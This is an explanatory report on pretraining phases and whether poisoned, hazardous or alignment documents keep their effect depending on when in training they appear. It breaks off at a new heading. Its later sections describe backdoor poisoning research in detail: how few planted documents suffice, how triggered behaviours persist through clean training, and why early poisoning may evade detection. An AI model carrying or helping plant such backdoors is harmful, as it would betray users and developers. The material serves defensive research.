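# When safety-relevant and hazardous documents appear in pretraining, and whether their effects last

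## What are the phases of pretraining, and what counts as persistence?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a piece of text. In the long first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Developers then train it further on conversations and problems until it works as an assistant. Much of a model's knowledge and some of its behavioral tendencies come from pretraining. The pretraining text can include documents that an attacker has planted, technical documents that could help someone cause serious harm, and writing about how AI systems behave or should behave.

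Pretraining presents documents in a fixed order, most of them only once or a few times. A document may come near the start, with trillions of tokens still to follow, or in the last few per cent. In practice, it matters whether a document's position changes its effect on the finished model. If the effects of early poisoned documents fade, developers can concentrate their checks on late data. If documents about good behaviour work as well when added at the end as when included from the beginning, developers can add them to a nearly finished model with little extra training. Only a handful of studies from 2024 to 2026 address this question directly, and they tend to change the amount of text along with its position.

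### One training run from start to finish

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage of a family of models and comes with the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). The table follows the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before it answers. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

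| Phase | Amount | Learning rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Climbs to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, falls to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, the rest mostly mathematics |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Starts at 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falls to zero | About a third web pages and PDFs; the rest code, mathematics, questions and answers, reasoning traces, instructions |
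| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Climbs again to 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falls to zero | 66% midtraining mix, 34% long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.27 million prompts with model-written answers |
| Preference training (DPO) | 150,000 pairs of answers | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, falling | A better and a worse answer to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,400 steps on a pool of 105,000 prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, constant | Mathematics, code, instruction following, chat |

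Developing the base model, the model before any assistant training, took over 90% of the compute. Ettinger and colleagues reasoned that a few million good documents would barely affect a run of that size, so they kept small sources out of pretraining and saved them for midtraining. The same reasoning would apply to documents about AI behaviour, which are scarce and mostly have to be generated by developers.

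Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, and uses a smaller mix of higher-quality data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong) places it "usually in the 'cooldown' of pretraining", when the learning rate is falling, and notes that most frontier models now have such a phase. The name is not settled, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, calls much the same phase the "annealing phase".

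Documents in midtraining do not always meet a low learning rate. In Olmo 3, midtraining began at about seven times the rate at which pretraining had ended, and the rate came close to zero only in the final stretch. The long-context extension, which teaches the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, then raised the rate again. The data mix also shifted towards assistant-like text well before post-training began. About 6% of the midtraining tokens were instructions with answers, and another 8% were worked reasoning.

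Midtraining also varies greatly in size. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.2 trillion in midtraining, including long-context training. That makes midtraining 29% of the base model's tokens, compared with 2.5% for Olmo 3 when counted the same way. A document in midtraining could be followed by 3 trillion tokens in SmolLM3 but at most 150 billion in Olmo 3. The order of the phases varies too. Ettinger and colleagues report that long-context extension came before midtraining in Llama 3.1, after it in Qwen 3, and only after supervised fine-tuning in GLM 4.5.

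Some models, though not Olmo 3, then go through continued pretraining, which is extra next-token training on a base model that has finished pretraining and midtraining. A company might use it to teach a released model about the company's field. Researchers like it because they can insert documents without paying for a whole pretraining run, but results from a finished model may not carry over to one still in the middle of training.

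Post-training comes last and turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but the training text is now good answers to prompts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model gets two answers to the same prompt, and the update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's training pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, eight per prompt for Olmo 3. A program or another language model scores them, and the update makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

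Post-training is small compared with pretraining. The fine-tuning tokens amount to less than 1% of what the base model had already seen, and the learning rate in DPO is about 600 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. Learning rates are hard to compare across training objectives, so that ratio is only a rough guide to how much the weights move. Unlike pretraining, post-training uses data aimed directly at how the model answers people.

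### What a document can leave behind

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted to make the model behave as they want. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. A hazardous document contains information that could help someone cause serious harm, as some biology papers do, but nobody wrote it to corrupt a model. Alignment documents are texts, mostly synthetic, that describe AI systems behaving well or explain the principles they should follow. A developer wants the effect of a poisoned document to disappear and the effect of an alignment document to last. With hazardous documents, the developer usually wants the model never to learn the content.

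These documents can leave a model with either knowledge or a disposition. Knowledge is what the model can state or work out when asked. For example, a model that has read papers on how to grow a dangerous virus may be able to answer questions about the procedure. A disposition is what the model tends to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, then measured how often the models showed misaligned behaviour. The texts might also have taught the models facts about AI, but the researchers wanted to know whether the models' behaviour had changed.

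Pretraining can change a model's knowledge without changing its dispositions, or the reverse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts while explaining why acting on them would be dangerous. This is meant to leave the model with knowledge of the subject but make it less inclined to help with misuse. Removing the pages takes away the knowledge, and Sam and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had seen no harmful text were, if anything, more willing to comply with harmful requests. Poisoned documents can also affect either one. They can plant a false fact, which is a kind of knowledge, or a backdoor, which is a disposition that a trigger activates.

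An assistant that refuses every question about a pathogen may still have all its knowledge of the pathogen, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. To measure what a model knows, researchers need to ask questions it will answer, such as multiple-choice items on the subject, or test the base model, which has had no refusal training beyond any in its pretraining data.

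### Four tests of persistence

Persistence means that a document or set of documents still has a measurable effect after later training that does not include it. Whether an effect persists depends on what that later training is.

**Later clean pretraining** is ordinary text unrelated to the safety-relevant or hazardous documents, but it can run to trillions of tokens. Researchers test a checkpoint saved just after the last of these documents, then test the model again at the end of pretraining. For a backdoor, they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. For knowledge, they measure accuracy on questions or the probability the model assigns to the original text.

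**Post-training** is far shorter and often works directly against the effects of pretraining documents. About 90,000 of the fine-tuning prompts for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, or 4%, come from safety datasets. Sam and colleagues put their models through a standard recipe that draws on two of the same datasets. A harmful disposition that survives such a recipe has withstood correction as well as the passage of time. The recipe may also reinforce a good disposition, which makes the contribution of pretraining harder to identify.

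A base model continues text and an assistant answers requests, so the test usually changes between the two stages. Sam and colleagues gave their base models the openings of harmful requests to complete, and gave the assistants requests from four standard safety benchmarks. The difference between those two scores doesn't measure decay. The sound comparison is between models that are at the same stage but had different pretraining.

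In **benign fine-tuning**, someone trains the finished assistant on harmless data for an ordinary purpose and accidentally weakens its safety behaviour. Sam and colleagues trained their model for one pass over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then measured again how often it complied with harmful requests. This is probably the most realistic of the four for a model that a company adapts to its own needs.

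**Tampering.** Later training can also aim to remove safeguards or restore removed knowledge. An experimenter fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, or on the subject the developer filtered out, and records how its score rises with the number of steps or examples. The natural measure is how much training the model needs to match one that never had the safeguard. For filtering, persistence means that the model still lacks the removed knowledge. Sam and colleagues also searched for strings of characters that raise compliance when added to a request, but these adversarial prompts don't change the weights, so they test robustness rather than persistence.

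All four need a control, which is a model with the same training minus the documents in question. Suppose a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour on 60% of prompts after pretraining and 20% after post-training, while its control shows it on 10% and then 5%. The effect has fallen from 50 percentage points to 15, so 30% of it remains. Without the control, a reader would see only the fall from 60% to 20% and conclude that a third remained. The two answers are close here, but they differ more when post-training changes the behaviour of every model, poisoned or clean.

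### Three ways to study timing

In a uniform design, researchers spread the documents evenly over the whole of pretraining. Sam and colleagues say that all earlier work on safety data in pretraining applied it uniformly from the start. Researchers can compare models trained on more, fewer or none of these documents to establish that the documents have an effect and how it grows with the dose, meaning the number of such documents or tokens the model is trained on. They cannot use this design to learn how timing changes the effect, because every part of the run gets the same share.

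The moved start is the design that Sam and colleagues adopted. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each and brought in their safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before the start point, the models saw only text that had passed a safety filter. If the safety data make up a constant share *r* of the mix from the start point *s* onwards, a run of *T* tokens has a dose of

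dose = *r* × (1 − *s*) × *T*.

The stretch with safety data is then 600 billion tokens long for a start at 0%, 480 billion for 20%, 240 billion for 60%, and zero for the last model. As Sam and colleagues point out, a model that starts earlier therefore also sees more safety data. The extra data may fully explain any advantage of an early start. It can't explain an advantage of a later start, which could come from the smaller amount of safety data, the longer training on filtered text, or both.

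In every model trained with safety data, the data continue until the end of pretraining, and only the starting point varies. The design therefore cannot show whether the effects of early safety data would fade if the developer stopped supplying such data partway through pretraining.

The remaining design keeps the number of documents fixed and varies when they appear in pretraining. For example, a researcher could put 1,000 poisoned documents in the first tenth of pretraining for one model, the middle tenth for another, and the last tenth for a third, while keeping the rest of the text and its order the same. Density also matters, since 1,000 documents packed into a few batches may have a different effect from 1,000 spread over a tenth of the run.

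| Design | First exposure | Dose | Clean pretraining after the last document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform placement | Same in all models | Same, unless the researcher varies it | None |
| Moved start | Varies | Shrinks as the start moves later | None |
| Fixed dose, moved | Varies | Same in all models | Varies with position |

Only the fixed dose isolates timing, because the models differ only in where the documents appear. It also takes a lot of compute. A researcher can branch the late model off a checkpoint of the clean run, but the early model needs almost a full pretraining run of its own, and repeating each position to see how much of the difference is chance multiplies the compute needed. Even a clear result would leave the cause open, since early and late documents differ in the learning rate when the model trains on them, in how much the model has already learned, and in how much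 text comes afterwards.

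## Why would it matter when a document is seen?

Each of those differences could make a document's position matter, but they don't all favour the same position. The table lists four possible mechanisms and the placement each one favours when the dose is fixed. The favoured placement is the one with the largest effect on the finished model, whether or not the developer wants that effect.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Placement it favours |
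|---|---|---|
| Decay | Later training overwrites what the document taught | Late |
| Receptiveness | The same document changes the model more at some points in the run, partly because of the learning rate | Wherever the model takes up most |
| Entrenchment | Later learning builds on early content, which makes that content harder to remove | Early |
| Readiness | A model has to know a subject before safety writing about it can teach more than a surface habit | After the model has learned the subject |

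### Decay

A model stores everything it learns in one set of weights, so training on new text can disturb what it learned from earlier text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took checkpoints of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Olmo models, at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed pretraining from each, with 4 million tokens per step (one update of the weights), and inserted passages about invented people and institutions, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. They then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens.

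Each exposure raised the probability that the model gave to the invented facts, and the gain then shrank. The share of the gain that remained, *R*, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of later steps, *t*:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁).

For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word, so every tenfold increase in later training removed another 25% of the original gain. The gain from paraphrased passages faded a little more slowly, with *a* at 0.21. The measurements stopped at 6 billion tokens of later training, but extrapolating the line for the repeated passages gives a complete loss after about 105 billion, which is less than 2% of Olmo 3's pretraining.

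On a curve of this shape, forgetting is fast at first and then slow. A model forgets as much of a document between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens after seeing it as it does between 10 billion and 100 billion. A document's position should therefore matter a great deal near the end of a long run and hardly at all between the first and second quarters.

Full pretraining runs show the same pattern. *Hubble* (2025) trained a suite of models to study memorisation. In four runs, it inserted 256 copies of each test passage, all during a chosen stretch of pretraining. Memorisation rose as the copies were inserted, peaked once the model had trained on them all, and then fell. Models trained on the passages early finished with lower memorisation scores than models trained on them late. This is close to the fixed-dose design and is probably the best evidence for late placement, at least for text that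 a model memorises.

How recently a model saw a document can matter more than how often it saw it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI. Codes that appeared very late could leave a stronger trace than codes that appeared earlier and far more often. The trace also depended on what else was in the data. In one test, codes that appeared twice looked memorised when other codes in the same run appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. An experiment on timing therefore has to keep the other planted documents the same.

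A fact that has faded from a model's answers may still be in its weights. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people under made-up names, one set after another. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, its internal values while it processes a prompt. The classifier distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). After 30 passes over all six sets shuffled together, accuracy was still about 63%. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, the activations for its names became like those for the most recent set. So the activations mainly reflect how recently the model was trained on something, but later training on everything together doesn't fully erase the original order.

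It is unclear whether the same trace forms during pretraining from scratch, or whether it affects what a model does. However, other evidence indicates that forgetting can be reversed. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which targeted fine-tuning made models leak more of the pretraining text they had memorised. For hazardous documents, a low score on direct questions may therefore understate what someone could recover. Backdoors may fade differently under clean training, because ordinary text seldom contains the trigger.

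### Learning rate and receptiveness

At a lower learning rate, a document changes the model's weights less, but the text that follows also does less to overwrite it. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the oldest checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly than the youngest, with *a* at 0.20 against 0.26. It also trained at a much lower learning rate, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ against 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same constant rate for all checkpoints (and smaller batches), the oldest checkpoint lost its advantage on repeated passages, with *a* at 0.35 against 0.29 for the youngest. The slower forgetting therefore seems to have come from the learning-rate schedule rather than from anything the model had learned between the two checkpoints.

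The same study measured receptiveness as the immediate gain in probability from each exposure. The gain did not grow between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, even at a constant learning rate, although it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. However, *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, reports that Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. It suggests three factors that may interact: how much capacity the model has left, how well it handles language, and what other data compete for the same capacity. For example, an untrained model has plenty of capacity but can't yet represent a sentence well enough to store it.

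In a midtraining study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues varied both the start time and the share of specialised data. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, adding computer code from different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens, at 10% to 80% of the mix. When code was introduced early, the 80% mix gave the best results on code. When it was introduced at 105 billion tokens, the 80% mix did much worse than a 10% mix.

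They also tested whether a developer who starts late can catch up by using a larger share of code. They compared 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, 20% starting at 63 billion and 30% starting at 84 billion, and the later the start, the worse the results. They suggest this is due to a loss of plasticity, meaning that late in pretraining the model can no longer reorganise itself enough to absorb so much specialised data.

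The amount of code each model saw can't explain the decline. If each mix ran to the end of pretraining, as the set-up suggests, the three models saw about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the models that started later saw more. The learning rate could explain part of the decline, because it fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. If each token of code is weighted by the learning rate at the time, the three amounts are equivalent to roughly 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5 billion tokens at the peak rate. By that measure, the model that started last received about half as much as the other two, so a loss of plasticity may not be needed to explain its weaker result.

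The poor result of the 80% mix at 105 billion tokens is harder to explain this way, because at the same learning rate it still delivers eight times as much code as the 10% mix. The abrupt change of data may be the cause. Liu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, a model that saw 20% code from early on did better on Python than one that switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens. For the larger model, the losses were 2.13 and 2.22 respectively, where lower is better. The late switch still beat having no code phase, which gave a loss of 2.31.

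These are very small models, and code is very different from the web pages they had trained on. Liu and colleagues advise an earlier start when the post-training data differ more from the pretraining data. Alignment documents are mostly ordinary prose, so the start time may matter less for them than for code.

### Entrenchment

Documents seen early could also have an advantage because later learning builds on them. If later skills come to rely on internal features the model learned from those documents, training can't easily change the features without damaging the skills. An effect entrenched this way might look weak at the end of pretraining and still outlast a stronger one during further training.

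The closest test is *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), which mainly used models with 135 million parameters and about 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained each model on a collection of texts about music, then fine-tuned it on chemistry and measured how much it retained from the music texts. In one experiment, every model was trained on the music texts exactly once. The researchers varied the share of these texts mixed into pretraining from none to all, and used the rest in a separate stage after pretraining.

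Immediately after the separate stage, models were worse at predicting music if more of it had been moved into pretraining. After the chemistry training, those models were better at it than the others. This happened with collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the separate stage until the models stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to scores immediately after that stage, but it still reduced forgetting. A developer who tests only immediately after the separate stage would miss this benefit.

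Every model in the first experiment was trained on the same amount of music text, but the early and late texts differed in more than timing. The early texts were scattered among web pages, while the late ones came in an unmixed block. The mixing may have made the knowledge durable, in which case the same texts mixed equally thinly into the last tenth of pretraining would have lasted as well. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that mixing lets a model represent new material in specialised features that later updates disturb less. They also measured how well the models predicted text, and those results may not carry over to dispositions.

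Some evidence suggests that what a model learns early can last through the whole of pretraining. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorisation through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model family. Much of it arose very early, before the models had developed basic generalisation. Intervening on a small set of parameters that had been influential early in pretraining removed memorised text from the final model. However, the text that models recite best tends to recur throughout the data. The study suggests that this repetition helps protect the text from being forgotten, and a document that appears only once, near the start, lacks that protection.

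Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that an aligned model tends to revert towards its pretraining behaviour when fine-tuning disturbs it, which they call elasticity. Its performance on the alignment task drops quickly at first, then much more slowly once it nears the pretrained model's level. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. More alignment training didn't prevent it, and the models with the most of it reverted fastest when the researchers fine-tuned them in the opposite direction.

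Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. If a small new dataset disturbs the model, then for each older dataset *i*

size of dataset *i* × loss of fit to dataset *i* ≈ constant.

Olmo 3's pretraining data are about 130 times the size of its fine-tuning data, so by this rule the model's fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen about 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

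The rule depends only on the sizes of the datasets, so it isn't evidence for entrenchment, even though pretraining comes first and lasts longest. Ji and colleagues derive it as though the model had learned everything together, which means a billion tokens of alignment documents would get the same protection at the start of pretraining as at the end. Elasticity is therefore a reason to use a large amount of alignment data, but not to place it at any particular point in training. The content of the later training matters too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection (2026)* builds on this work and finds that a few kinds of example cause most of the damage, namely those that conflict most with what the aligned model would have predicted.

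Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage, so entrenchment doesn't mean that the model becomes harder to change overall. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to follow instructions, and the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on an instruction-following benchmark than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They also added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer the model had trained, even though they had lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

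This fits the finding that, at a constant learning rate, OLMo's latest checkpoint forgot repeated passages faster than earlier checkpoints did. Both results suggest that a model late in pretraining is fragile, whereas Liu and colleagues describe one that has become too rigid. Both can be true, since an update may disrupt old abilities without teaching new ones well. Springer and colleagues did not compare content from different parts of pretraining, so early content could still be the hardest to disrupt. They also saw no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens.

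### Readiness

If a document explains why a request about growing a virus is dangerous, a model that already knows some virology could connect the warning to the procedures that make the request dangerous. A model that knows no virology might learn only that certain words go with refusals. The two models could behave alike on requests that resemble the training text but differ on a request that describes the same procedure in unfamiliar terms. If prior knowledge matters in this way, safety data should work best when it is introduced later in pretraining, and the benefit should be clearest on those unfamiliar requests.

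None of these studies tests that prediction for safety data, but the work on invented facts offers some clues. After 168 billion tokens of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo learned so erratically that Chang and colleagues could not fit most of its forgetting curves, while the 7-billion-parameter model learned steadily at about the same point. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can learn facts stably, and that smaller models may need more.

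Beyond that point, they found little sign that readiness keeps growing. Some of their test questions required the model to combine several sentences from a passage, and the immediate gain on these questions was no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. But understanding a passage about an invented Martian government takes only ordinary language and general knowledge. A model might need much more training before it knows enough virology to understand a warning about it.

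The early memorisation in Pythia isn't strong evidence against readiness either. A model can memorise a sentence without being able to use it, and a memorised warning could be the kind of surface habit at issue. The experiments in which Sam and colleagues moved the start time give more direct evidence, and readers can judge their explanations for the 20% and 60% start times alongside those results.

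### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens and has 1,000 documents to place in the training data. In the early version, the last document appears after 100 billion tokens and is followed by 900 billion tokens of unrelated text. In the late version, the last document appears at the end of training. In both versions, the model initially shows the changed behaviour on test prompts 60 percentage points more often than a control model does.

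Suppose first that there is only decay, and that the effect halves with every 300 billion tokens of later text. The effect of the early documents halves three times, to 7.5 points by the end of pretraining, while the effect of the late ones is still 60. Post-training then removes 80% of what is left, leaving 1.5 points for the early documents and 12 for the late ones. Late placement therefore has the larger effect both before and after post-training.

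Now suppose that 40% of the early effect becomes entrenched, and that neither later text nor post-training can remove this part. The late documents have no entrenched part because the model has had no time to build on them. At the end of pretraining, the early effect is

60 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/8) = 28.5 points.

Of this, 24 points are entrenched and 4.5 are not. Post-training cuts the 4.5 to 0.9.

| | Early, end of pretraining | Late, end of pretraining | Early, after post-training | Late, after post-training |
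|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay only | 7.5 | 60 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Decay and entrenchment | 28.5 | 60 | 24.9 | 12 |

With entrenchment, late placement still leads by a wide margin at the end of pretraining, but early placement leads after post-training. The ranking flips whenever more than about 18% of the early effect becomes entrenched. But if post-training is weaker and removes only half of the unentrenched effect, late placement stays ahead, 30 points to about 26. Two research groups could therefore run the same pretraining experiment, apply different post-training, and reach opposite conclusions about when to add the documents.

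## Does a poisoned document survive the rest of pretraining?

Backdoors are a convenient way to test these mechanisms. Ordinary text seldom contains the trigger, so later pretraining neither repeats nor directly contradicts what the poisoned documents taught the model. Researchers can also test any checkpoint by adding the trigger to a prompt. The largest experiments of this kind are in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The paper mainly studies how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, but some of its smaller experiments also vary when the model sees them.

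### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, so the largest model saw 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the shortest run used 6 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

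The planted behaviour was a denial of service, in which the model should write gibberish when the prompt contains the trigger and write normally otherwise. A base model can do this, so the researchers could measure the backdoor during pretraining. They had the models continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

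The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier experiments had set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which fits many pretraining experiments into one run, also did this, using 0.01% for a denial-of-service backdoor and 0.1% for a backdoor that makes the model reveal its prompt. At 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, assuming they had the same average length as those Souly and colleagues used. If a few hundred documents are enough, a larger training set gives the developer little protection.

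During training, models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents also showed similar backdoor effects, even when one had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as another. This suggests that the clean text between poisoned documents erased little of their effect. However, the larger models may have learned more from each poisoned document, which would hide some forgetting.

### Where 250 random documents fall

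When *N* documents are placed at random in a run of *T* tokens, the average stretch of text after the last one is

*T* / (*N* + 1).

For 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, that is about 1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the run. On average, 25 of the documents fall in the final tenth. The probability that none does is

0.9²⁵⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 4 in a trillion. Even the final hundredth of the run contains at least one poisoned document about 92% of the time.

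The models in the main experiment therefore kept seeing poisoned documents almost until the researchers tested them. A backdoor is present at the end of pretraining when its documents are spread across the whole run, but this result doesn't show what would happen if all 250 documents came in the first tenth, followed by at least 234 billion clean tokens.

The main experiment does put a rough limit on how quickly the effect can fade. Suppose that every document adds the same amount to the backdoor, and that this contribution halves with every *H* tokens of later training. For documents spread evenly over the run, the dose that remains at the end is

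remaining dose = *N* × *H* / (*T* ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*)).

If a poisoned document's effect on the 2-billion-parameter model halved every 5 billion tokens, the 100 documents in the 20-billion-token run would end with the effect of 34 fresh ones, and the 250 documents in the 80-billion-token run with the effect of only 23. But the attack with 100 documents failed and the attack with 250 succeeded, so a half-life of 5 billion tokens is too short. The half-life has to be at least about 15 billion tokens for the successful attack to have the larger remaining effect.

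This model is crude, and it fails if a late document can easily revive a backdoor that has mostly faded, or if documents have more effect at some learning rates than at others. The limit is also loose. With a half-life of 15 billion tokens, 234 billion clean tokens would wipe out practically all the effect of documents from the first tenth of the largest run. The main result is therefore compatible with early poison either lasting or disappearing.

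### Clean training after the last poisoned document

To test timing more directly, Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The original run had 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens. The researchers resumed it from step 71,000 and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

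For 100 steps, Souly and colleagues put poisoned sequences in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each affected batch. The attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned sequences the model had seen, but the model needed to see more of them when they made up a larger share of each affected batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters. Fifty poisoned sequences contribute to only one update if they are all in the same batch, but to fifty updates if each is in a separate batch.

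They did not test this hypothesis separately, and they expect the effect to matter only when batches contain many poisoned sequences. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread much more thinly. If 250 documents were scattered at random over Pythia's pretraining run, they would usually all land in different batches. If the hypothesis is right, spreading the documents this thinly does not weaken the attack and may even strengthen it.

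To test whether the backdoor would last, Souly and colleagues waited until the attack success rate had reached nearly 100%, then continued pretraining on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly in all three mixtures they followed, but at different rates. In one mixture, the success rate fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The three backdoors had looked almost equally strong at the start, so a test immediately after poisoning would not have predicted which would last. With only three cases, they drew no conclusion about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longer.

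This experiment shows that a backdoor can fade even when later text doesn't contain its trigger. But 1,700 steps were only about 2% of Pythia's remaining pretraining, and the planted dose was large. The mixtures described above put between about 2,000 and 51,000 poisoned sequences into 100 steps. A backdoor learned from 250 scattered documents could fade faster, or it could last longer because the model learned it over a longer period.

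### The same poison at three points in pretraining

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues kept the amount of poisoned data fixed and varied when it appeared in training. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences. They trained all three at the low learning rate the original run had reached by step 142,000, and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

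All three checkpoints had a high attack success rate after four batches. A model that had seen a quarter of its pretraining data was about as easy to poison as one that had seen nearly all of it. When the researchers used each checkpoint's original learning rate instead, the checkpoints needed roughly the same number of batches, though results from the earliest one were noisier. This is evidence that susceptibility to this kind of poison changes little over the last three quarters of pretraining. It is weak evidence about the start of the run, because even the earliest checkpoint had seen about 73 billion tokens.

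They also fitted an equation to their Pythia results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^*b*).

The paper describes *b* as the number of poisoned samples, but it presumably counts whole batches, since the equation then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The equation has no term for the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on, but this doesn't mean that training on clean text afterwards makes no difference.

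To test whether the backdoor lasted, the researchers followed only the latest checkpoint. They trained it on five poisoned batches and then on 995 clean ones, which took it to the end of the original schedule. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor was still somewhat effective at the end. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when models forgot invented facts.

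If the logarithmic decline continued at the same slope, much of a backdoor planted at step 35,000 could survive the roughly 108,000 clean steps that follow, about a hundred times as many as the researchers tested. The backdoor's success rate would fall by the same amount each time the number of clean steps grew tenfold. The first thousand steps contain three tenfold increases and the remaining 107,000 contain about two more, so the rate would fall about two-thirds as much after the first thousand steps as during them. For example, if it fell from 100% to 70% in the first thousand steps, it would end at about 50%.

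That is a long extrapolation, and it probably overstates how well an early backdoor would last. The experiment took place at the lowest learning rate in the run, where clean text does least to overwrite earlier learning, whereas an early backdoor would have to survive much higher rates. The five poisoned batches also contained 5,120 sequences, about 20 times the number of documents in the main result. Souly and colleagues did not follow the two earlier checkpoints to the end of pretraining, which would have tested early poisoning much more directly.

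Early poisoning may have another advantage for an attacker. Immediately after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German when the prompt contained only a string similar to the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected most of these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this makes an early backdoor harder to detect, because it would be less likely to be triggered by accident during testing. However, it might also be weaker by the end of pretraining.

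### Poison first, last or shuffled in fine-tuning

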